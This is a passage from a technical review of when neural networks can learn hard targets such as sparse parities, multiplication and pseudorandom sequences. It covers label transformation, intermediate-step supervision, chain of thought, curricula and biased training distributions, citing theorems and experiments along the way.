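A learner that can transform the labels does not have to pay the price that the information exponent suggests. Let y = z³ − 3z. The label y does not correlate with z, but its cube does:

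E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324

Cubing the labels therefore lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It cannot be 1 for an even function such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because every transformation of y takes the same value at z and −z, so it cannot correlate with z. Squaring the labels gives a correlation with z² − 1, so this function's generative exponent is 2.

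SGD can produce such transformations by itself if it sees the same example twice. The first step on an example changes a unit's weights by a multiple of yx. When SGD uses the example again, the weighted sum w·x has shifted by an amount proportional to y‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is about d. The slope σ′(w·x) now depends on y, so the gradient contains terms in y² and y³ as well as y. With squared loss and fresh examples, the signal at the start of training contains only y.

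According to the review of earlier work in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, networks that reuse training examples can learn single-direction targets with a generative exponent of at most 2 from slightly more than d examples. Nearly all standard targets, including all polynomials, meet this condition.

Zhang and colleagues extended this result to multi-index models, which depend on x through several weighted sums instead of one. If the target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of these sums, a network with one hidden layer learns it from about d examples in about d² time, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. No method can do better, apart from such factors, because any method needs a number of examples proportional to d, even with unlimited computation.

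In the proof, the network trains its first layer on the whole training set for many steps. Near the start, each step roughly multiplies a unit's weights by a fixed matrix calculated from the examples, which shrinks the random noise relative to the hidden directions. Suppose a unit's weights start with equal components along two hidden directions and one noise direction, and each step multiplies these by 1, 0.8 and 0.4. After ten steps, their relative sizes are 1, 0.11 and 0.0001, so only the noise has almost gone. After 50 steps, the second hidden direction has almost gone too, at about 0.00001. Training of the first layer must therefore stop after the noise fades but before the second hidden direction does, and the output layer can then fit the target.

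The theorem applies only if every hidden direction is detectable from this matrix at the start, which excludes targets in which some directions become detectable only after the network has learned others. The loss function also has to suit the target, because the slope of the loss determines how the labels enter the matrix. Zhang and colleagues argue that this requirement is reasonable because engineers can choose the loss for a given task. Like many proofs in this area, theirs assumes that the layers are trained one after the other.

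Transforming the labels does not help with parities. Each label y is +1 or −1, so y² = 1 and y³ = y, and no transformation adds information. Reusing examples can still reduce the number of different examples needed. Barak and colleagues found that networks trained repeatedly on the same examples, with a penalty on large weights, could learn sparse parities from far fewer than dᵏ examples. The networks often memorised the training set first and learned the parity much later. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with reuse, the smallest possible number of examples is of order d^max(Leap/2, 1). For a parity of six inputs out of 100, this would be about a million instead of 10¹⁰.

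### Hierarchies of labels

The theorems on staircases and multi-index models keep the number of relevant inputs or directions fixed, so they do not cover targets built up through many levels. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that deep networks can learn such targets if every example has many labels. A photograph, for instance, might have separate labels for dark regions, curves, wheels and cars.

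Daniely assumes that the n labels, each +1 or −1, form a hierarchy with r levels. A label at the first level is the sign of a polynomial in the inputs, of degree at most K and with coefficients of limited size. A label at a higher level is the sign of such a polynomial in the labels below it. The learner does not know which level each label belongs to.

The network is a series of blocks with shortcut connections. Each block has a layer of fixed random weights and an output matrix that starts at zero, so an untrained block passes the signal on unchanged. Training goes through the blocks in order and changes only their output matrices. Each stage is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima.

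The first block can learn all the first-level labels, because a wide layer of random units can approximate any polynomial of low degree. Its outputs have the correct signs but might be far from the exact values, such as 0.1 where the label is 1. The second-level labels are simple functions of the exact first-level labels, but may not be of these inexact outputs. Daniely proved that further blocks bring the outputs closer to +1 and −1. Once they are close enough, the next block can learn the second level, and the process repeats up to level r.

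For fixed K, the size of the network, the number of examples and the training time all grow polynomially, but the exponents are high. The bound on the error contains the factor n^(2K + 1) divided by the number of examples. With n = 1,000 labels and K = 2, the bound is useless below about 10¹⁵ examples.

The hierarchy can be very deep. For any circuit of polynomial size, some hierarchy includes the circuit's output as a label. Parity is a simple example. If the labels include the individual inputs and the running products x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, each new product depends on only two simpler labels. The network can then learn a parity of any size because the extra labels supply the intermediate steps.

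Daniely suggests that hierarchies of this kind help to explain why deep learning works, since people have filled the internet with labels ranging from very simple to very complex. A simplified model supports this idea. It treats the brain as a circuit with r layers of d units, where each unit depends on at most K units in the previous layer. A person cannot describe the circuit but can provide many labels, each a majority vote over a few randomly chosen units in one layer. Daniely proved that enough of these labels almost always form a learnable hierarchy. With 100 inputs and votes over three units, the theorem requires more than about 60,000 labels per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

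The theorem differs from practice mainly in requiring every training example to carry all of its labels. As Daniely notes, a photograph of a dog is usually labelled "dog" or "animal", but not both. The loss function is also unusual because it becomes infinite when an output has the wrong sign or an absolute value above 1.

Training one block at a time also works only because the extra labels give every block something to learn. Barak and colleagues provided no intermediate labels when they tested deep networks on parities with more inputs than any single layer's activation function could multiply together. Training one layer at a time could not beat guessing, while training all the layers together reached almost perfect accuracy.

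## How do intermediate steps make a hard task learnable?

A network can fail completely to learn a task made of easy parts, yet learn it quickly when training includes labels for the intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with 28 × 28 black-and-white images, each containing one straight line of random length, position and angle. An image is labelled +1 if its line slopes upwards and −1 if downwards. The network receives k images at once and must output the product of their labels, which is a parity of slopes.

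The network had two parts. A convolutional network turned each image into a single score, using the same weights for every image, and a second network combined the k scores into an answer. End-to-end training used a loss that depended only on the final answer. Decomposed training added a second loss that compared each image's score with the slope of its line.

End-to-end training worked with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. Decomposed training found a good solution within 2,500 steps.

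### Signal and noise in end-to-end training

With three images, the final label is y₁y₂y₃, where yⱼ is the slope label of image j. The network needs a gradient that depends on y₁ to learn to recognise the slope in image 1. But y₂y₃ is equally often +1 and −1, so the final label carries no information about y₁ as long as the network cannot recognise the slopes in images 2 and 3.

An untrained network's scores correlate slightly with the slopes by chance. If this correlation is 0.05, the useful part of the gradient is multiplied by 0.05 with two images and by 0.05² = 0.0025 with three, while the random variation between examples stays about the same size. Averaging away the noise therefore takes about 400 times as many examples with two images as with one, and 160,000 times as many with three. Labelling each image separately prevents this shrinkage.

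Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the ratio of signal to noise in the last layer of the image network at the start of training. With end-to-end training, it was extremely small from k = 3 onwards. They also proved a bound for an idealised version, in which the d pixels are normally distributed and the slope label is the sign of an unknown weighted sum of them. The variance of the gradient between possible targets is then at most of the order of

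G² × (k log d / d)^(k/2)

where G again measures the size of the network's gradients. For d = 784 pixels, and ignoring constants, this is 0.09G² for one image, 0.02G² for two and 0.004G² for three. The constants could change these numbers a lot, so the measurements are better evidence about the actual network.

Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio (2016) had already reported a similar failure. Their network had to recognise Pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, in images and apply a simple logical rule to them. They blamed local minima. According to *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022), Gülçehre and Bengio proposed avoiding these minima by labelling the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead attribute the failure in their experiment to uninformative gradients. The two explanations suggest different remedies,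 because widening the network or restarting from new random weights can help against local minima but does little when the gradient barely depends on the target.

### A parity of 10 inputs out of 30

The same effect makes hidden parity learnable. If S contains 10 of 30 inputs, there are 30,045,015 possible sets, and gradient descent needs about that many examples per step to detect the signal from the correct set.

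Now suppose each training example also shows the running products. The first is the product of two members of S, the second multiplies that result by a third member, and so on until the ninth, which is the final answer. Each running product is the product of two numbers the learner can already see. There are 435 possible pairs at the first step and 703 at the ninth, where the learner can see the 30 inputs and eight earlier products. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to detect the signal at each step.

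Over all nine steps, the learner has 5,079 candidate pairs to consider instead of 30 million candidate sets. The total work is the sum of the work at each step, whereas without the running products the learner has to find all ten inputs at once. Staircase functions have a similar advantage because the label already contains their simpler parts. Here, somebody who already knows S has to supply the running products.

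### Proofs that written steps help

A language model can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The model predicts each new token from all the previous ones, so each step it writes becomes an input to the later steps.

Wies and colleagues were the first to prove that training on intermediate steps can make an unlearnable task learnable. They studied a recurrent network with normally distributed starting weights, trained by SGD to learn the parity of an unknown half, S, of the inputs. The training sequences contained the parities of pairs of members of S, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. A polynomial number of examples and updates is enough with these steps, whereas gradient descent on the average loss without them needs exponentially many updates for nearly every S.

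During training, the network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. When it answers a new question, it relies on its own earlier steps, which may contain mistakes. Wies and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates, measured when the earlier steps are correct. If nine steps each have an error rate of 0.1%, the final answer is wrong at most 0.9% of the time.

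The result extends to every function that an efficient program can compute. Such a function has a circuit of polynomial size, and the training sequence can list the output of every gate. Each output depends on only a few earlier ones, so the network can learn it as a separate, simple task. An ordinary random initialisation is then enough, whereas the universality theorem for SGD without intermediate labels relies on a network with a learning algorithm built in.

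Even pseudorandom functions become learnable in this way, although no efficient algorithm can learn them from their final outputs if one-way functions exist. The intermediate labels reveal the secret key. For instance, if a gate XORs an input bit with a key bit, a single example labelled with that gate's output reveals the key bit. The theorem therefore assumes very detailed supervision, with a label for every gate. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels could bring a similar benefit.

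They also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model. With 32 inputs, it learned the task easily when given intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

### How a transformer finds the right inputs

In a transformer, an attention layer computes a weighted average of the information at earlier positions, with positive weights that sum to 1. To calculate a running product, the layer needs to put its weight on the right positions. Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this in a single gradient step when teacher forcing supplies the correct intermediate steps.

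At the start, the attention weights are all equal. Suppose the correct value of a step is z = ab, where a and b are earlier values, each +1 or −1. The gradient contains averages, over n examples, of z times the product of two earlier values. For the correct pair, this is abab = 1 on every example. For a wrong pair, it is usually +1 and −1 about equally often, so its average is only about 1/√n in size. If n is somewhat larger than d², the correct positions stand out, and one large step moves nearly all the attention to them.

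The attention layer then outputs the average (a + b)/2, which is 1, 0 or −1. The next layer applies a fixed function that turns 0 into −1 and both 1 and −1 into 1, which gives ab. Kim and Suzuki chose this function to suit parity and let attention depend only on position. The network's form therefore suits the task, but its starting weights contain no information about S.

With a different arrangement of steps, the transformer needs to find only one input at a time. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used sequences that add one member of S per step. If the running parity is +1, the next running parity equals the new input, and if it is −1, the next running parity is the opposite of that input. Once the network takes the current running parity into account, the correct input is perfectly correlated with the next token, and the other inputs are uncorrelated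 with it.

Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can learn from these sequences with about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, when k is slightly smaller than d. Without the steps, a transformer trained with limited memory and a fixed number of passes through the data needs exponentially many examples in k. A network of the same size can represent the parity without writing any steps, so the steps are needed only for learning.

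In experiments with 100 inputs, a one-layer transformer with one attention head learned parities of k inputs, for k from 20 to 100, when the intermediate steps were present. The number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k. Without the steps, training ran out of its budget of examples at k = 4.

Training repeatedly on the same examples can partly replace the intermediate steps. For parities of six inputs out of 20, most transformers learned from 10,000 examples within 1,000 passes, compared with five passes when the steps were present. A four-layer transformer learned the same task from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests why more data can hurt. In a small sample, different parities are slightly correlated by chance. As the sample grows, these correlations disappear and the gradient approaches the population gradient, which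 is uninformative.

### Training without correct earlier steps

Teacher forcing matters because early mistakes can ruin all the later steps. Kim and Suzuki trained four versions of their transformer on 100,000 examples with 64 inputs, 32 of them in S:

- Training on the final answer alone made no progress.
- When the loss included the steps but the network had to build on its own earlier steps, the steps improved while the final answer stayed at chance. Training eventually became unstable.
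- With teacher forcing, the network learned the parity.
- With a check on its own steps, it also learned the parity, one level at a time.

The check recognises an untrained step by its output, which is −1 for almost every example. Its attention is spread over many inputs, so their average is close to 0, and the next layer turns that into −1. The network tests its steps on extra random examples without labels and blocks the later steps until the earlier ones give varied outputs. In theory, learning the parity of 32 inputs then takes five updates, one each for groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The method removes the need to feed in correct steps, but training still requires them because the loss compares every step with its correct value.

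### Tasks that need many inputs at once

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of difficulty, the globality degree, that also applies to tasks other than parity. It is the smallest number of input tokens that give noticeable information about the answer when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the input. A parity of k inputs has globality degree k, provided k is at most half of d.

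In the main example, the input lists the connections in a graph of 2n points, which form either one loop or two separate loops of n points each. The network must decide whether two given points are in the same loop. Any n − 1 of the connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 within 100,000 steps, each with 512 new examples. For models with 25 million and 85 million weights, the number of steps needed also rose rapidly with n.

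A test can overstate what a network has learned. In an easier version of the task, where the connections were random, a transformer soon answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. But Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it used shortcuts, such as the number of connections at each point, instead of following paths.

"How Far Can Transformers Reason? The Globality Barrier and Inductive Scratchpad" conjectures that an ordinary transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays bounded as the input grows. The paper proves that gradient descent on the population loss fails to learn a version of the loop task with one or three loops.

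Writing out intermediate steps can lower the globality degree because each step depends on only a few tokens. With running products, the degree of a parity falls from k to 2. In the loop task, the model can follow the connections from one of the given points and write down each point it passes, which lowers the degree to 3. Transformers trained on such steps learned the task easily.

However, letting a model write intermediate steps is not enough by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their negative result to a transformer that can write any intermediate text but whose loss depends only on the final answer. The theorem covers networks trained from scratch, so a pretrained model, which may already write useful steps, might still improve from feedback on its final answers alone.

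Revealing part of a solution can be enough to make the rest learnable. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a sequence in which each new value is a parity of three hidden bits. It explains that revealing one of the bits leaves a parity of two, and learning that takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length L instead of L².

A model trained on written steps may still fail when a problem needs more steps than its training examples did. In the loop task, a transformer trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of 12. Abbe and colleagues solved this by hiding every previous step except the latest, so the model had to learn a rule it could apply repeatedly. With this method, transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and in one format, those trained on additions of up to 10 digits could handle 18 digits.

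### Removing the steps from multiplication

A network can sometimes keep the benefit of written steps after it stops writing them. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) trained the language model GPT-2 Small to multiply whole numbers. At first, the training examples included the partial products of long multiplication. For 12 × 34, these are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add to 408. The digits were in reverse order because multiplication works from the last digit to the first.

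Once the model could write the steps, the researchers continued training it while gradually removing tokens from the beginning of the steps. For seven-digit numbers, they removed eight tokens per pass through the data, so all 148 were gone after about 19 passes. By the end, the model gave the answer directly.

Each removal changed the loss suddenly and could destabilise training. The researchers therefore reset the optimiser's running estimates after every removal. They also removed extra tokens from about 2% of examples to prepare the model for the next stage. In tests with seven-digit numbers, omitting either measure worsened the results, as did removing tokens twice as fast or removing them from the end of the steps first.

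The table gives the share of products that GPT-2 Small got entirely right.

| Digits in each number | Trained without steps | Writes the steps | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

For nine-digit numbers, the model that answered directly was also about 11 times faster than the one that wrote out its steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had earlier trained a model to reproduce the internal states of another model that wrote out its steps. That model reached 97% accuracy with four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit numbers.

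Gradually removing the steps has limits. GPT-2 Small could not handle 11-digit numbers once all the steps were removed. On school mathematics word problems, a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored 38% when trained without steps, 51% when the steps were gradually removed, and 68% when it wrote them out.

### What the failed multiplication network lacks

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two transformers to find out why ordinary training fails at multiplication. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, started from random weights and learned from the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. One was trained with intermediate steps that were gradually removed, and it got every test product right. The other was trained without steps and got about 1% right, as did a 12-layer version.

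Write the digits of the two numbers as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the last digit. To find digit k of the product, add up all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, then add the carry from the previous digit. Call this total the running sum. Its last digit is digit k of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

| Digit of the answer | Products | Carry from before | Running sum | Digit written |
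|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Middle | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With four-digit numbers, the last digit of the answer depends on only two input digits, but a digit near the middle depends on nearly all of them. The network trained without intermediate steps quickly learned the last two digits and the first, and later the third from the end. It never learned the other four, even though all the remaining loss came from them.

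When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit, the successful network's predictions changed for every answer digit that should depend on it, but many of the failed network's did not. They could also calculate the running sums fairly accurately as a weighted sum of the successful network's internal values, but not of the failed network's. The successful network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, where the second layer could retrieve the ones needed.

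They then fixed ordinary training by adding an auxiliary loss. They gave two attention heads in the second layer an extra output each, trained to predict the running sum at every digit, and added the squared error of these predictions to the loss. The two-layer network then got 99% of the products right without training on written steps. It again learned the outer digits first, but then worked inwards to the middle.

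The repair is strong evidence that the network failed because it lacked the running sum. It is weaker evidence for Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the network was stuck in a local optimum, because a very flat saddle would also produce a plateau. Multiplication without intermediate steps is also possible. In results that Deng and colleagues cite, a model with two billion weights reached 95% on four-digit numbers and 90% on five-digit numbers.

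Part of the difficulty may also come from writing the numbers in a single line. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) proposes a two-dimensional grid containing the products of all pairs of digits. The products that belong to the same digit of the answer lie along a diagonal, so a network with 321 trainable parameters can multiply by working with neighbouring cells. Like the auxiliary loss, the grid gives the network part of the method in advance.

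### Computing an answer without changing the weights

A language model that has learned Gaussian elimination can in principle solve a hidden parity from examples in its prompt. It can write out the equations, solve them and apply the resulting rule. This takes no gradient steps, so the limits on learning parity by gradient descent do not apply. The model's weights need to contain a general method for solving equations, which it could have learned from textbooks, but not the particular set S.

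Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this on parities of 10 inputs out of 100, for which there are about 17 trillion possible sets. They gave the model 100 labelled examples and up to five attempts to write a program that computes the rule, then used another 100 examples to select the best program. They compared this with training on the same 200 examples and with asking a model to label new inputs directly.

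| Method | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Training models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights from scratch | 50–51% |
| Fine-tuning pretrained models of the same sizes | 50–51% |
| GPT-5-Thinking labels inputs directly, without running code | 47% |
| GPT-5-Thinking labels inputs directly and can run code | 79% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program without running code | 50% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program and can run code | 100% |

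Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 100% when it wrote a program and could run code. Training the small models on 100,000 examples instead of 200 did not raise their accuracy above chance.

These results confirm that a model can find a hidden parity while answering, at least when it has a computer to do the calculations. They do not show that the model used elimination, though elimination would work. With 100 examples and 100 unknowns, elimination usually leaves at most four candidate sets, and the other 100 examples can identify the right one.

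Without code, the model would have to write out the calculation. Elimination on 100 equations takes more than 150,000 binary digits, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. This may explain why GPT-5-Thinking failed without code, although newer models may do better. The comparison with training is also uneven, because the trained models were much smaller than the ones that wrote programs.

A model that computes while answering has the same limits as any other efficient algorithm. GPT-5-Thinking could run code, but when the labels came from SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, its programs were right 50.1% of the time.

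## How do the training data and pretraining change what can be learned?

The proofs that gradient descent fails on hidden parity assume that each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If most of the inputs are +1, the same function can be easy to learn. Whether a network can learn a function therefore depends on the training distribution, which is how often different inputs appear in the training data. It can also depend on whether the network has already learned something related.

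### Parity with unbalanced inputs

Suppose the d inputs are independent and each has mean m, so it is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. Multiplying the label y by an input xᵢ gives a product of k − 1 inputs if i belongs to S, and of k + 1 inputs if it does not. These products have averages of mᵏ⁻¹ and mᵏ⁺¹, so the gap between them is

mᵏ⁻¹ − mᵏ⁺¹ = mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²)

Balanced inputs have m = 0, so for k above 1 the gap is zero and no single input gives any information about S. For any other mean strictly between −1 and 1, the gap is nonzero, so each member of S can be identified on its own. A learner can then test the d inputs separately instead of searching all sets of size k.

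| Mean of each input | Share of +1s | Gap for k = 3 | Gap for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0.037 |
| 0.999 | 99.95% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With a gap of 0.037, a few thousand examples are enough to pick out 20 relevant inputs from 100, whereas a learner with balanced inputs faces 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) notes that this method also works when some labels are wrong. If 10% of them are wrong, the gap shrinks by only a fifth. Nobody knows an efficient method for balanced inputs with the same share of wrong labels.

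Real inputs are rarely perfectly balanced. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) studied d inputs of ±1, each with its own random mean. They proved that SGD on a network with one hidden layer can learn any function of a fixed number of these inputs from about d² examples. With balanced inputs, learning a parity of six of them is conjectured to take about d⁵ examples.

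They proved a similar result for normally distributed inputs, with targets that depend on one weighted sum of the inputs, z. For example, training stalls on z³ − 3z because this function does not correlate with z. If a shift in the inputs adds μ to z, the target becomes (z + μ)³ − 3(z + μ), and its average product with z is 3μ². At μ = 1 this is 3, the same as for the easy target z³.

Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that hard targets are rare. But the shift in this case typically moves each input's mean by about one standard deviation, which is not small. The result for ±1 inputs also depends on k staying fixed. With k = 50 and means of 0.5, the gap is about 10⁻¹⁵, far too small to detect.

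### Correlated inputs

A signal can also come from correlations between inputs that are individually balanced. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) used ordinary random inputs for half of the examples. In the other half, all members of S had the same value, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the remaining inputs were random. Because k was odd, the label equalled that shared value. Over all the examples, the product of the label and an input therefore averaged ½ for inputs in S and 0 for the others.

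They proved that gradient descent can learn the parity in this case. In some of the hidden units, the first step makes the weights on the inputs in S much larger than the weights on the other inputs. Those units then depend almost entirely on the sum of the inputs in S, and later steps learn to combine their outputs to compute the parity.

Linear methods, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features, do not have this option. With N features and a weight vector of length at most B, their hinge loss on at least one of these targets is at least

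½ − B√N/(2ᵏ√2)

For k = 41, a million features and B = 1,000, this differs from ½ by less than a millionth. Always answering 0 gives a loss of 1, so a linear method may learn the correlated half of the examples but makes almost no progress on the rest. However, the guarantee for networks requires about k³⁴ inputs, ignoring constants, which is more than 10²⁸ for k = 7.

In a more practical test, a network with 512 hidden units classified the sum of three handwritten digits as odd or even with almost 80% accuracy, while linear methods barely beat guessing. This supports the claim that networks can outperform linear methods, but it does not test the proof's explanation, because the images did not follow the special distribution.

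### Curricula

A network trained only on unbalanced examples can fit them perfectly and still be useless on balanced ones. With 100 inputs of mean 0.95, an unbalanced example contains 2.5 values of −1 on average, compared with 50 in a balanced example. The remedy is a curriculum, which presents the training examples in a planned order.

Cornacchia and Mossel trained a network with 100 hidden units on the parity of 20 inputs out of 100. They first trained it on inputs of mean 0.95 until it fitted them, then switched to balanced inputs. The network's error on balanced inputs stayed at ½ throughout the first phase and fell quickly to zero after the switch. The whole run took 16,000 epochs, or rounds of training. A network trained only on balanced inputs had made no progress after 25,000 epochs.

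They also proved that a network trained with a two-stage curriculum can learn any parity of k of the d inputs, for even k, in about d³k⁸ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in d even when k grows with d. The proof uses an unusual loss based on the covariance between output and label. With the hinge loss, the bound rises to d¹⁹.

This curriculum requires someone to label inputs that the designer chooses, but in practice the dataset is often fixed. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) therefore studies datasets in which a small fraction of the examples are sparse, meaning they contain few −1s. If this fraction is below about d⁻⁴, a network that trains on the sparse examples first can learn a parity of k bits, for fixed k, in about d steps. With the examples in random order, noisy SGD needs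 at least about d² steps when k is at least 6. This lower bound applies only to very large batches, of about 10¹⁶ examples for d = 100.

Their experiments used ordinary batches of 64 examples and a parity of five inputs out of 100. The curriculum gave the largest reduction in the number of examples needed when 1% of the data was sparse, but it slowed training when half of the data was sparse. It did little for some targets with several parts. When the target was a sum of two products, one of five inputs and one of six others, the curriculum helped the network learn only the shorter product.

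A curriculum can fail if the easy examples follow a different rule from the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that equal the parity of one set when the input contains few +1s and the parity of another set otherwise. Training on inputs with few +1s reveals the first set but gives no information about the second. They proved that, for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails to learn at least one such function in polynomial time. They conjecture that changing the distribution gradually would work.

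### Mixing easy and hard problems

The easy examples can also be shorter versions of the problem. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that require a chain of lookups. Suppose a text states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model also has to know that quarterbacks play football. In the general task, the network starts from one of N items and follows 2k lookup tables in turn. Half of the tables are in the input, and the network has to learn the other half.

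A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can represent this task. But a statistical query algorithm given only full-length chains needs either a number of queries exponential in k or an exponentially small tolerance. If training also includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, gradient descent can learn the task from about k⁴N⁶ examples. Once one layer can follow chains of length 4, the next layer only has to join two of them to follow chains of length 8.

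The proof covers a simplified transformer and holds whether the short chains come first or all lengths are mixed. In a mixture, each layer gets almost no useful gradient until the layer below it has learned its part, so the network still learns the lengths from shortest to longest. Wang and colleagues also found that a standard transformer failed to learn chains of length 4 when trained only on those chains, but succeeded when trained on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4.

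The same approach helps with modular addition, the task of adding N whole numbers and giving the remainder after division by q. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, made some of the training examples easier by replacing many of the numbers with zeros, then tested the networks on uniformly random numbers without the extra zeros. They did the same for the parity of all the bits in a string, using shorter strings as the easy examples.

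| Task | Ordinary training data | Mostly hard examples, some easy | Every level of difficulty equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 16 numbers modulo 257 | 1.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Add 128 numbers modulo 257 | 1.3% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Parity of 32 bits | 50.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of 256 bits | 50.2% | 99.4% | 50.2% |

For addition, an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5% of the modulus, which here means off by at most 1, so guessing would be right about 1.2% of the time. The results for 256 bits show that training with too many easy examples can work as badly as training with none.

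Saxena and colleagues also compared their fixed mixture with a curriculum that began with easy examples. For 128 numbers, the mixture averaged 95.8%, while the curriculum averaged 85.1% and varied much more between runs. Replacing numbers with another fixed value worked as well as replacing them with zeros.

Another approach makes the target easier without changing the inputs. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) describes training a network on the sum's remainder modulo q and modulo a larger number, Kq. The sum passes a multiple of Kq less often than a multiple of q, and its remainder modulo Kq determines its remainder modulo q. With a tenth of the training data, this method matched or beat the use of zeros.

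Medvedev and others use the term "positive distribution shift" for deliberately training on a different, more helpful distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some families of functions can be learned under some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same.

A data shift that helps one training method may harm another. According to *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), a one-layer transformer can learn parity from unbalanced inputs in a single gradient step, but the same imbalance always makes the result worse when training includes written intermediate steps. This is probably because the correct pair of inputs for each step stands out less clearly. If the next step is the product ab, the product of a wrong pair, ac, has a correlation of m² with it, where m is the mean of the inputs. This correlation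 is 0 for balanced inputs and 0.81 when the mean is 0.9.

A special training procedure can also make a network less reliable on inputs that differ from its training data. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to track the state of a simple machine by writing out each step, then gradually removed the steps. As they removed more steps, accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

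### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Pseudorandom number generators produce sequences that look random but follow a fixed rule. A linear congruential generator, for example, replaces its current number s with the remainder when a × s + c is divided by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence starting at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers can learn to continue such sequences for values of a and c not in the training data. They succeeded for moduli up to 2³² when the modulus was the same as in training, and up to 2¹⁶ when it was new.

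*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studied a harder family of generators, which includes the default one in NumPy, a widely used programming library. These generators scramble the bits of s and output only some of them. For a modulus of 2²⁰, a transformer with random starting weights reached only 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps of 512 sequences each, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

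Starting from a network trained on a modulus of 2¹⁸ avoided this long plateau. Adding a few sequences with a smaller modulus early in training improved the results further. With both changes, transformers exceeded 90% accuracy after seeing about ½√m numbers of a new sequence, or 512 numbers for m = 2²⁰.

Adding even a few easy sequences to the training data can help a great deal. For a modulus of 2¹⁸, the best results came from initially taking 1% of the sequences from a modulus of 2¹⁶, then reducing this share to zero. The network benefited even when it did not learn to predict the easier sequences.

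The benefit seems to come from how the network represents numbers. It groups them by the pattern of zeros in their binary digits, and the same grouping works for larger moduli. A network with random weights has to learn this grouping before its deeper layers can learn much, whereas a pretrained network starts with most of it.

The 4% result shows failure within a fixed training budget, so longer training from scratch might still succeed. Even pretraining does not make the full-size generator practical to learn. NumPy's default generator has a modulus m of 2¹²⁸, so if the ½√m rule continued to hold, a network would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers.

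### When pretrained weights help

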